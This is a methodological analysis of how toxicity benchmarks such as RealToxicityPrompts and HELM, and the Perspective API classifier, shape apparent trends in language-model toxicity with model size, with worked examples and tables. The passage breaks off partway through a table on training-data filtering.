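Gehman et al., DeepMind and HELM all tested models on RealToxicityPrompts, but they used different numbers of prompts and generated continuations differently. Some of these differences only add noise, while others can change whether a larger model looks more toxic than a smaller one.

### The share of toxic prompts

Half of RTP's source sentences are toxic, whereas roughly 0.1% to 3% of online content is abusive, according to earlier research cited by Gehman and colleagues. An average over all RTP prompts therefore does not estimate how often a model writes something toxic in everyday use.

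The mix of prompts also affects comparisons between models. If a share *t* of the prompts is toxic, then

overall toxic fraction = (1 − t)·n + t·x

where *n* is the model's toxic fraction after non-toxic prompts and *x* its toxic fraction after toxic ones. Take an invented small model with n = 1% and x = 8%, and a larger one with n = 0.8% and x = 12%. The larger model matches the tone of its prompts more closely.

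| Share of toxic prompts | Small model | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07% | 0.91% | −15% |
| 5% | 1.35% | 1.36% | +1% |
| 22% (as in RTP) | 2.54% | 3.26% | +29% |
| 50% | 4.50% | 6.40% | +42% |

Three researchers could each measure this pair correctly and reach different conclusions about whether size reduces toxicity, increases it or has no effect.

HELM's figures for TNLG follow the same pattern. The 530-billion-parameter model has a lower toxic fraction than the 6.7-billion-parameter model after toxic prompts (0.091 against 0.096) and a higher one after non-toxic prompts (0.025 against 0.021). In a pooled average, the larger model would look more toxic if fewer than about 44% of the prompts were toxic, and less toxic if more were. Both gaps are within the noise, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence of a real difference between the two models.

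Most studies report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, so the mix of the two doesn't affect their results. The LLaMA paper's overall averages combine them, so they depend on the share of RTP prompts that are toxic, which is 22%. DeepMind's chart is more useful because it groups the prompts by toxicity score, and a reader could weight the groups to match a particular setting.

Weighting the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) cannot make them a sample of ordinary text, because many of the non-toxic prompts are the first halves of toxic sentences.

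### Neutral openings and no prompt at all

BOLD's prompts are sentence openings from Wikipedia, not selected for toxicity. In HELM, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had a toxic fraction of 3.4% after non-toxic RTP prompts but less than 1% on BOLD. The way Gehman and colleagues selected sentences for RTP probably explains part of the gap. Subject matter may explain more of it, since RTP's text came from web pages linked on Reddit.

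BOLD better shows how a model continues neutral, factual writing, but its toxicity rates are so low that a size trend is hard to see. These low rates can also suggest a trend that other prompts don't support. For example, the smaller OPT model was clearly more toxic than the larger one on BOLD, but the two were equally toxic after non-toxic RTP prompts.

Without a prompt, the subject of the generated text depends mainly on the model's training data, so the researcher has less influence over the result. The model still needs a starting token. Gehman and colleagues used a start-of-text marker for GPT-2 and GPT-3, a control token for CTRL, and a full stop for GPT-1. A full stop suggests the middle of a text, so GPT-1 had a slightly different task from the others. Such differences matter little within a family, because every size can start from the same token.

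### Prompts the models may have seen

Some models probably saw RTP's sentences during training. Given the 29% overlap between the source of the prompts and GPT-2's training data, GPT-2 would have seen the original endings of about 29,000 prompts if the prompts were spread evenly over the source documents. The share could be lower for toxic prompts, because OpenAI excluded some offensive Reddit forums from its data. But Gehman and colleagues found that the data still included at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later restricted.

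Memorisation could contribute to a size trend in LLaMA, as it could in Pythia. The human endings in RTP have an average toxicity score of 0.38, far above that of LLaMA's continuations, so a model that reproduced more of them would score as more toxic.

A rough calculation shows how much recall this would take. LLaMA's average score rose from 0.107 at 33 billion parameters to 0.128 at 65 billion. If recall were the whole explanation, the larger model would have to reproduce the human ending for an additional

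(0.128 − 0.107) / (0.38 − 0.107) ≈ 8%

of the prompts. That is a lot for prompts of about 12 tokens. The figure would be higher still with recent versions of Perspective, which give the human endings lower scores. Memorisation may contribute to the jump but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Comparisons between families are more exposed to this problem, because their training data overlap with RTP to different degrees.

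### Three sets of sampling settings

The table compares the three main tests. HELM's prompt count and default cut-offs come from Pozzobon and colleagues. Its temperature comes from Stanford's AIMS project, which describes the later release v0.4.0. Neither source gives a length limit for HELM.

| Setting | RTP study (2020) | Gopher | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 100,000 | About 10,000 | 1,000 |
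| Continuations per prompt | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Maximum length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | – |
| Temperature | 1 | – | 0.9 |
| Cut-off for unlikely tokens | Nucleus, 0.9 | Nucleus, 0.9 | Top-p of 1 and top-k of 1 by default |

The number of prompts affects only the precision of the results, provided that the researchers choose them at random.

The length of the generated text can affect measured toxicity. If every stretch of 20 tokens had an independent 3% chance of containing an insult, a text of 100 tokens would have a 14% chance. Longer continuations might also make a size trend steeper, since small models tend not to sustain an abusive passage beyond a few words. But other factors can outweigh length. The Gopher models wrote up to 100 tokens and had toxicity probabilities between 0.36 and 0.44 after non-toxic prompts, while GPT-2 reached 0.48 with only 20 tokens.

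Temperature and the cut-offs change which tokens the program picks. Temperature rescales the model's probabilities:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A sampling temperature (T) of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the likely tokens even more likely. The nucleus cut-off is also called top-p. A top-p of 1 removes no tokens, and a top-k of 1 is the same as greedy decoding.

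These settings can create or hide a difference between two models. Suppose a small model assigns next-token probabilities of 0.60 and 0.32 to two neutral words and 0.08 to an insult, while a larger model assigns them 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The table shows how often each model would write the insult.

| Sampling method | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 8.0% | 12.0% |
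| Temperature 0.9, no cut-off | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 0% | 12.0% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |

In the small model, the probabilities of the two neutral words add up to 0.92, so nucleus sampling discards the insult. In the larger model they add up to only 0.88, so the insult stays in. A moderate difference in probability therefore determines whether a model can produce the insult at all. Under greedy decoding, neither model produces the insult, because it is not the most likely word in either.

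Averaging over the many tokens and thousands of prompts in real continuations smooths out these sudden changes. Even so, the sampling method may account for some of the disagreement between model families. DeepMind and Anthropic, which found a clear rise after toxic prompts, used nucleus sampling. GLaM's researchers and Meta, who found no rise or one only at the largest size, used other methods. These families also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sampling method. A researcher could isolate it with little compute by running the same family with each method.

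### One model, two tests

The RTP study and HELM both tested the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which makes it possible to see how far the test itself changes the result.

| Prompts | Toxicity probability, RTP study (k = 25) | Toxicity probability, HELM (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.87 | 0.305 |
| Non-toxic | 0.50 | 0.117 |

Much of this gap comes from the number of continuations sampled. In the RTP study's unprompted test, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.44 in batches of 25 texts to 0.65 in batches of 100.

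It is possible to put an upper limit on how much the extra continuations explain. For a single prompt, let *u* be the chance that five continuations are all non-toxic. The chance that 25 are all non-toxic is then u⁵. The average of u⁵ over many prompts is at least as large as the fifth power of the average of *u*, so

toxicity probability at k = 25 ≤ 1 − (1 − toxicity probability at k = 5)⁵

The upper limits for HELM's two figures are 0.84 and 0.46. GPT-3 should fall below them because the prompts within each group are not equally provocative. The RTP study nevertheless reported higher values, 0.87 and 0.50.

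HELM used only 223 toxic prompts, so sampling error could raise the limit enough to cover the reported value. But variation between prompts should keep the real figure well below the limit, so something besides the number of continuations probably lowered HELM's results. Possible causes include the lower temperature, HELM's use of the score for one passage instead of the whole text, changes in Perspective, and changes that OpenAI may have made to the model. The two tests together do not show which of these mattered most.

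Combining GPT-2's result from the RTP study with a larger model's result from HELM would make toxicity appear to fall sharply with size. GPT-3's results on the two tests show that the change of test could account for most or all of that fall.

### How HELM counts repeated text

HELM's default settings of top-p 1 and top-k 1 also contradict each other. Pozzobon and colleagues point out that if a model's interface prioritizes top-k, the five continuations will probably be identical. The toxic fraction then falls, because HELM counts repeated text once but still divides by five.

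For example, a model that answers a prompt with five differently worded insults gets a toxic fraction of 1 for that prompt. A model that repeats one insult five times gets 0.2, although every continuation is toxic. Toxicity probability is 1 in both cases.

This could explain why Cohere's models look so much less toxic than the others. The table shows their results on toxic prompts in v0.2.2. The last two columns give counts calculated from the published rates, assuming there were 223 toxic prompts, the number inferred earlier.

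| Parameters | Toxicity probability | Toxic fraction | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic continuations counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.085 | 0.017 | 19 | 19 |
| 6.1 billion | 0.072 | 0.014 | 16 | 16 |
| 13.1 billion | 0.085 | 0.018 | 19 | 20 |
| 52.4 billion | 0.094 | 0.019 | 21 | 21 |

In every row, toxicity probability is about five times the toxic fraction. Across the four models, HELM found 75 cases in which a prompt led to at least one toxic continuation, and 76 toxic continuations in total. The smallest GPT-3 averaged about 1.5 toxic continuations per case.

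Cohere's interface probably gave priority to top-k and returned the same text five times. If so, the share of Cohere's continuations that were toxic is close to the toxicity probability, between 7% and 9%. In GPT-3, Jurassic-1, TNLG and OPT, that share ranges from 8% to 10.5%. Most of the apparent fivefold gap between Cohere and these families would then be an artefact of the counting rule.

This is an inference from published averages, and a ratio of five does not prove it. Rare toxic continuations can produce the same ratio without any repetition. If each continuation had an independent 1.7% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among five would be 8.2%, nearly five times as high. This would explain Cohere's results only if all the toxic prompts were about equally likely to provoke abuse, whereas in the other models, toxic continuations cluster on particular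 prompts.

Two other pieces of evidence support the repetition explanation. In a separate test on writing disinformation, HELM's researchers found that Cohere's models produced nearly identical texts each time. Cohere's expected maximum toxicity is also consistent with repetition. If the five continuations of a prompt are identical, this metric is the average score of one continuation. Averaged over toxic and non-toxic prompts, weighted by their numbers, it is about 0.09 to 0.10 for the four Cohere models, close to LLaMA's averages of 0.104 to 0.128 from a single greedy continuation. It is possible that Cohere's continuations were all different, but its models would then be unusually mild, because the most toxic of five continuations would score lower on average than LLaMA's only one.

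T5's results are a reason not to rely too heavily on the disinformation test. HELM reports that T5 also repeated itself on that test, but after toxic RTP prompts its toxicity probability was 0.036 and its toxic fraction 0.014. That is about two different toxic continuations for each prompt that had any, so T5 can't have returned five identical texts for all of those prompts. The counting rule also cannot explain T5's low toxicity probability.

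Stanford has published the continuations, so anyone can check the inference about Cohere by counting the distinct texts for each prompt. Recalculating the toxic fraction with repeats included would then give the correct figure. It would still not be fully comparable with the figures for other families, because greedy decoding and sampling can produce different amounts of toxic text from the same model.

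The artefact could easily be mistaken for an effect of size. Without Cohere, the average toxic fraction after toxic prompts was only 4% higher in the four models with 175 to 178 billion parameters than in the four with 6 to 7.5 billion. Adding Cohere's 6.1-billion-parameter model to the smaller models lowers their average from 0.089 to 0.074, which makes the larger models appear 25% more toxic. Using 0.072 for the Cohere model instead of 0.014 shrinks the difference to 8%.

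The counting rule also distorts rankings. Pozzobon and colleagues, who worked at Cohere and its research arm, reported that Cohere's models dominated the top places in HELM and were all among the ten least toxic. They described the rule in an appendix but did not discuss its effect on that ranking.

Within Cohere's family, no size trend appears after the correction. Toxicity probability is 0.085 for the smallest model and 0.094 for the largest, a difference of two prompts out of 223. If each prompt effectively received one continuation, the standard error of each figure is about 0.02, so the data are compatible with a considerable rise or fall with model size.

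## How the Perspective API shapes the trend

Every size trend described so far, apart from Anthropic's, was measured with Perspective scores. The classifier makes many mistakes. If it misjudges text from small and large models in the same way, the direction of the trend doesn't change. But mistakes that depend on how a model writes, or on the date of the test, can create a trend or hide one.

### What the score means

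Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues reported in 2020 that the comments came from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and that the classifier separated toxic from non-toxic comments with an AUC of 0.97. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed a decade of research with the tool in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They report that it later covered 18 languages and had been trained on 38 million records.

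Two features of this training affect how well the scores describe language models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* points out that the classifier was trained on comments from forums and discussions, so model output lies outside its training domain. The labels also differ from the published definition, which requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues found that the labelling instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone.

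Researchers disagree about whether a Perspective score is a probability. Gehman and colleagues say Jigsaw calibrated the classifier so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the text is toxic, and DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* gives the same interpretation. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, because Jigsaw's documentation describes normalising them on a set of texts that was half toxic and half non-toxic.

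Both descriptions can be right, since a classifier is calibrated only for a particular mix of texts. Suppose a score *s* is the correct probability in a balanced set, and toxic and harmless texts each get the same spread of scores elsewhere. If a share π of some other set is toxic, then

probability that a text is toxic = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·(1 − s))

With π = 0.5, this equals *s*. With π = 0.1, a text that scores 0.9 has a 50% chance of being toxic, and with π = 0.01 the chance is about 8%. A text with a given score is therefore less likely to be toxic when toxic text is rare, as it is in unprompted text and ordinary tasks.

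### How an error changes a trend

Let *p* be the true share of a model's texts that are toxic, *d* the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags and *f* the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Then

measured toxic fraction = d·p + f·(1 − p)

In the invented examples below, the classifier flags 80% of the small model's toxic texts and 1% of its harmless ones.

| Situation | True toxic share, small → larger model | Measured toxic fraction | Measured change |
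|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors on both models | 2% → 3% | 2.6% → 3.4% | +31% |
| More false alarms on the larger model (f = 1.5%) | 2% → 2% | 2.6% → 3.1% | +19% |
| Larger model's abuse is harder to detect (d = 55%) | 2% → 3% | 2.6% → 2.6% | +2% |
| Jigsaw retrains the classifier between the two tests (d = 60%, f = 0.5%) | 2% → 3% | 2.6% → 2.3% | −11% |

If the Perspective API's error rates are the same for all models, they don't change the direction of the trend, but false positives make it look flatter because they add a similar amount to the measured toxicity of smaller and larger models. The effect is much stronger when toxicity is rare. If the true share of toxic text rose by half, from 0.2% to 0.3%, the measured share would rise by only about 7%.

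Errors that depend on style are more serious for research on size, because larger models write more fluently and stay on topic for longer. Retraining the classifier is harmless if researchers score all the models in a family with the same version, but it can distort the comparison if they score the models months apart.

### Groups, dialects and subtle abuse

Perspective tends to give high toxicity scores to text that mentions certain groups. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition to address it, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as rare for a commercial provider. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), an audit of the tool, found that scores for some well-known examples had improved since 2017 but that false alarms persisted in common uses. OpenAI's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society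 (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) cited this bias and a similar one against African American English as reasons to add human raters.

The DeepMind researchers tested the effect of dialect by using tweets as prompts. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 after tweets in African American English and 0.59 after tweets in what the study calls White-aligned English. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and gave average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the classifier. However, because the human sample is small, the standard error of the difference between the two ratings is about 0.045, and a real gap of several percentage points is possible.

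Such biases could produce a size trend through the "like-for-like" behaviour that Rae and colleagues proposed to explain their results. If a larger model is better at keeping to its prompt's dialect or subject, it will more often continue in a dialect that Perspective scores too highly, or mention a group again. Its toxicity score would then rise even if its text were no more abusive.

Dialect probably contributes little to the trends in RTP, because African American English is rare in web text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* cites an estimate that it makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4, a large web collection. Perspective's errors on sentences that mention groups are a more plausible problem. Gehman and colleagues selected half of their sentences because Perspective had scored them at 0.5 or more, so RTP should contain unusually many harmless sentences that Perspective wrongly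 scores as toxic. A model that stays on the subject of such a sentence is likely to get a high score too. This probably doesn't fully explain the Gopher result, though, since the larger models in the paper's example did add real insults.

Perspective also misses abuse that depends on background knowledge or context. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective systematically overlooked implicit hate speech and labelled replies opposing hatred as hateful. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a set of deliberately difficult examples and found what they called troubling shortcomings in several categories of toxicity. If larger models express hostility more subtly, Perspective would understate how much toxicity increases with model size. Base models that continue web text with open insults may not often express hostility subtly, but a more capable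 model can.

Model size could also affect the score through text length, though the evidence on the direction of this effect is mixed. The 2020 audit mentions users' complaints that shorter texts were more likely to count as toxic, whereas the GLM-130B researchers saw scores rise with sentence length. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an limit absent from the published documentation. A 20-token continuation is far below this limit, and most of Gopher's 100-token continuations probably fit within it too. But a continuation of 512 tokens, the maximum in the Pythia test, has around 2,000 characters, so Perspective would have ignored about three quarters of it. The limit would stop very long texts from scoring higher simply because they contain more chances for abuse, but length could still produce a difference in score between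 a model that stops after 100 characters and one that writes 500.

### High scores in detoxified models

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* provides the most direct evidence that the meaning of a high score can change from one model to another. The researchers reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter base model by removing training documents that Perspective scored as toxic, using a separate classifier to reject toxic continuations, and steering the model away from toxic text as it wrote. Together, these methods lowered toxicity probability after toxic prompts from 0.87 to 0.08.

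The researchers then had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters per text. They deliberately included many texts with high Perspective scores, which would otherwise have been too rare to study, and weighted the results to compensate. The raters judged whether a continuation added to the toxicity already in the prompt. Their agreement was only fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 across all versions of the model (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

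Detoxification worked on average, lowering both the human toxicity ratings and the Perspective scores. But after strong detoxification, people considered most of the texts with Perspective scores above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Among the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

Much of this follows from the formula for the measured toxic fraction. As real abuse becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what the classifier flags, even if it flags harmless text no more often than before. A comparison between two heavily detoxified models may therefore depend more on how often each mentions gay people than on how often each produces abuse.

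The models in this experiment differ in how the researchers detoxified them, not in size, so the result does not show that Perspective scores small and large base models differently. The result is most relevant to size trends at low toxicity rates. Only 0.4% to 0.6% of the Gopher models' unprompted texts scored above 0.5, and false alarms could account for a large share of those. The slight decrease with size may therefore be unrelated to how much abusive text the models produced. A high score is better evidence of toxicity after toxic prompts, because real toxicity is much more common there.

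### Rescoring the same text

Jigsaw repeatedly retrained Perspective without assigning version numbers that researchers could request. It announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all. To measure how much the retraining changed scores, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old texts in 2023 and compared the results with the published scores.

They began with RTP itself.

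| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of human endings | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences scoring at least 0.75 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% (the paper reports 49%, which does not match its own counts). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

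The largest changes look like corrections. The toxicity score for the opening of a sentence about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The original score was probably high because the club's name includes an English sexual term. Sentences about internet-connected devices, Bitcoin and arthropods also went from toxic to non-toxic. Most of the prompts whose scores rose most contained obscenities inside longer or misspelled words, which the older version had apparently failed to detect. Many of the newly non-toxic prompts contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex", so Jigsaw seems to have reduced the bias against texts that mention groups.

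This changes what "after toxic prompts" means in the older studies. By the 2023 standard, nearly half of the prompts that counted as toxic in 2020 were not toxic. DeepMind's results are less sensitive to this change than most because its main chart groups prompts by score instead of dividing them at 0.5, but the scores could still be wrong.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the continuations from the 2020 study, and measured toxicity fell for all prompt types. When they used the new scores to sort the prompts as well, measured toxicity rose again, especially after toxic prompts. They consider this second method correct because it applies the same standard to prompts and continuations. Many researchers instead score new continuations but keep the published prompt scores, which makes models look less toxic after toxic prompts than they would under a consistent standard.

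Rescoring also changed the results for methods that reduce toxicity. On non-toxic prompts, the expected maximum toxicity of one recent method, UDDIA, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 when the researchers rescored texts that were only months old. UDDIA's developers had compared it with older methods whose scores came from an earlier paper. When the researchers rescored everything, UDDIA's advantage was smaller. A study that compared a small model's old scores with a large model's new ones would have the same problem.

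### HELM's ranking and the GPT-3 trend

In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models in HELM v0.2.2. On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. The instruction-tuned text-curie-001 moved the most. Its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090, taking it from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Expected maximum toxicity changed for 18 models, with 21 changes in rank.

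The ranking exaggerates some of these shifts, because many models have nearly the same toxic fraction. One of Anthropic's models dropped five places when its toxic fraction went from 0.093 to 0.095. Differences that small are well within the error from HELM's limited number of prompts, so the original order in the middle of the table was already unreliable.

The effect on size trends is easier to see within families. For each family, the table gives the largest model's toxic fraction minus the smallest's, calculated from the published and rescored results.

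| Family | Prompts | Published | Continuations rescored | Continuations and prompts rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Toxic | +0.017 | +0.015 | +0.012 |
| Jurassic-1 | Toxic | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.012 |
| TNLG | Toxic | −0.005 | −0.005 | +0.003 |
| OPT | Toxic | −0.011 | −0.011 | −0.011 |
| GPT-3 | Non-toxic | +0.014 | +0.008 | +0.009 |
| Jurassic-1 | Non-toxic | +0.004 | +0.004 | +0.003 |
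| TNLG | Non-toxic | +0.004 | +0.004 | +0.002 |
| OPT | Non-toxic | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

The increase for GPT-3 after non-toxic prompts was the clearest size trend in these four families, but rescoring the continuations reduced it from 0.014 to 0.008. The gap in toxicity probability shrank even more, from 0.036 to 0.013, as did the gap in expected maximum toxicity, from 0.029 to 0.005.

Almost all of this change comes from the largest model. HELM originally found at least one toxic continuation for about 91 of its roughly 777 non-toxic prompts, and the new scores reduced that to about 73. For each of the three smaller GPT-3 models, the number changed by at most two. Retraining Perspective might have changed how it scores the largest model's style of writing more than the others', but it seems more likely that Stanford scored the models at different times. The results for models recently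 added to HELM did not change at all, as expected if Stanford had scored them with the current classifier. If Stanford scored the largest GPT-3 model earlier than the smaller ones, part of the published trend came from comparing two versions of Perspective.

After toxic prompts, there is no clear evidence that the old errors had been hiding a size trend. With both prompts and continuations rescored, the average increase across the four families is 0.004, compared with 0.0015 before, and TNLG's small decrease becomes a small increase. But the new results are noisier because fewer prompts still count as toxic. The number of toxic prompts appears to have dropped from 223 to 116, since the toxicity probabilities of all four GPT-3 models are now multiples of 1/116.

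Sorting the prompts again also raised the toxic fraction in both groups, even though the continuations were the same. For the smallest GPT-3, it rose from 0.085 to 0.112 after toxic prompts and from 0.019 to 0.024 after non-toxic ones. The prompts that moved from the toxic group to the non-toxic group were milder than the rest of the toxic group but led to more toxicity than the typical non-toxic prompt. Moving them therefore raised both averages without changing the model's overall toxicity.

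### One passage or the whole text

Perspective can return a score for the whole text, called the summary score, and separate scores for the passages it picks out, called span scores. HELM uses the first span score instead of the usual summary score. The two should agree or nearly agree if Perspective treats a short continuation as a single passage, but they can differ considerably for a longer one. For example, if a continuation begins with a harmless sentence that scores 0.08 and ends with an insult that scores 0.92, and Perspective splits the text between them, HELM records 0.08, while the summary score may well be above 0.5.

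This rule applies to every model in HELM, so it doesn't by itself favour any size. It could understate an increase in toxicity with size if larger models more often write a harmless sentence before abusive text, or exaggerate one if their abusive text comes sooner. Pozzobon and colleagues do not report the rule's effect separately. Many models had the same results before and after rescoring, to three decimal places. Either the researchers kept HELM's rule when they rescored, or the choice of score made little difference to those models. Scoring the stored continuations both ways would show how much the choice matters.

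### Reasons to use Perspective despite its faults

Liang and colleagues chose Perspective for HELM because its faults were well documented, and they released the models' output so that others could test whether the conclusions depend on the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues could check HELM only because this output was available.

Anthropic used a different classifier and found that toxicity rose with model size. However, that classifier was also trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition, so it may share some of Perspective's biases. Hartmann and colleagues make the same criticism of Detoxify, a widely used open-source alternative trained on Jigsaw's competition data. According to its documentation, Detoxify rates profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. If two such classifiers agree on a trend, it is less likely to come from a technical quirk of Perspective, but people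 might still not see the same trend.

Human ratings are more independent, and they mostly support Perspective on average differences between models. Average human ratings fell along with Perspective scores in DeepMind's detoxification study, and the two agreed closely across NVIDIA's models. Neither study had people rate an ordinary random sample of continuations from base models of several sizes, which would most directly test whether Perspective's errors depend on model size.

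### Closure at the end of 2026

Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas in February. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Researchers still depend on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, scored seven models with it, partly because of its established credibility in research. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, from May, also used Perspective, but listed its limitations, including bias against African American English and difficulty with implicit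 toxicity. The researchers on the May paper stored every raw response, so others will be able to check their calculations after the service has closed.

After December, nobody will be able to run old and new texts through the same version of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They released identifiers instead of the texts, and recommend using the scores only as a fixed reference for historical comparisons.

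A researcher who already has access could still rescore some of the evidence on model size. The free service allows one query per second, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. At that rate, rescoring the 185,000 RTP continuations from HELM's 37 models would take a little over two days. Scoring a single model under the original RTP procedure, with 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, would take about 29 days.

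### Language-model judges and human raters

Some researchers have replaced Perspective with a language model instructed to rate toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration on X, did so because Perspective estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano correlated with human ratings at 0.77, and those from a small Gemma model from Google at 0.72. The researchers chose Gemma because it was much cheaper, and the whole job cost about 20 dollars. The study also cites earlier work in which GPT-4 Turbo's ratings agreed closely with human ones on English texts from RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts and continuations.

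These results suggest that language models can be useful judges, but they don't show that the judges are better than Perspective, because the study did not report how Perspective performed on the same posts. In some settings, Perspective has agreed poorly with human coders in recent comparisons. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's best F1 score for detecting incivility was 0.33. (F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Part of that failure is because Perspective was built to measure toxicity, which is not the same as incivility. Hartmann and colleagues also cite another 2025 study in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in realistic conditions but still did better than academic classifiers.

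Replacing Perspective with a language-model judge would not by itself solve the problems that affect comparisons between model sizes. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, offers its latest model under a single name, so the underlying model may change, as Perspective's did. Open models such as Llama Guard can be kept at a fixed version, but their definition of harmful text comes from a prompt, so researchers who use different prompts may measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend open models with clear version numbers, published prompts and, where possible, human labels.

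A fixed version would prevent changes over time but not errors that depend on style. For example, a judge might underrate fluent hostility more than crude insults, and so understate the toxicity of larger models. To check, researchers would need people to rate random continuations from the smallest and largest models in a family without knowing which model wrote them, and then compare the judge's errors at each size.

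## Training data and tuning as rival explanations

Comparing models from different developers would not isolate the effect of size, even with a perfect toxicity classifier, because the models also differ in training data and tuning. Researchers have measured how training data and tuning affect toxicity at a fixed model size, and both effects can be larger than the differences between sizes within a family.

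### Three training sets at one size

The Gopher paper includes a small comparison of this kind. Rae and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large web dataset, and tested it alongside the MassiveText model of the same size and OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The last two rows give the gap between the highest and lowest figures, first for these three models and then for the six Gopher sizes.

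| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, unprompted | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, unprompted | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, C4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 1.4 billion, MassiveText | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
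| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Spread across training sets | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Spread across Gopher sizes | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Rae and colleagues concluded that the choice of training data affects toxicity a lot, probably more than scale does. The table supports this for unprompted text. The toxicity probabilities imply that about 0.5% of the C4 model's texts were toxic, compared with 0.8% of the MassiveText model's and 2.2% of GPT-2's, while the range across Gopher sizes is only about 0.6% to 0.9%.

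The training sets rank in the same order. According to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 0.6% of documents in C4 and 4.3% of those in GPT-2's corpus have a toxicity score of at least 0.5. The figure for MassiveText is 0.8%, but that is for short passages, not whole documents.

The case for training data is much weaker after toxic prompts. Scores vary about as much across training sets as across model sizes. Both metrics are also close to their ceilings, so neither comparison would show a large effect even if there were one.

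Most of the difference between training sets also comes from GPT-2. The two DeepMind models differ by 0.06 in unprompted expected maximum toxicity, slightly less than the range across Gopher sizes. GPT-2 comes from another laboratory, which made its own design and training choices, so its training text may not explain the whole gap. Rae and colleagues also wrote that the C4 model was less toxic than every model trained on MassiveText, but in their table the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model was slightly less toxic than the C4 model after non-toxic prompts.

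A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-2 provides some indirect evidence that training data matter. Gehman and colleagues found that the two models had similar levels of unprompted toxicity, although GPT-3 is far larger, and suggested that this might be because their training data were similar. Wang and colleagues went further and attributed toxicity to the data, but their five NVIDIA models all had the same training data, and only an experiment that varies the data can show how much the data matter.

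### Removing toxic text

The most direct experiments train the same model several times on differently filtered versions of one corpus. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, DeepMind researchers removed C4 documents that scored above a toxicity threshold and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on what remained. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did the same with 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 and on the Pile.

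| Study and corpus | Removed documents scoring above | Data kept | Toxicity after toxic prompts | Toxicity after non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, C4 | No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
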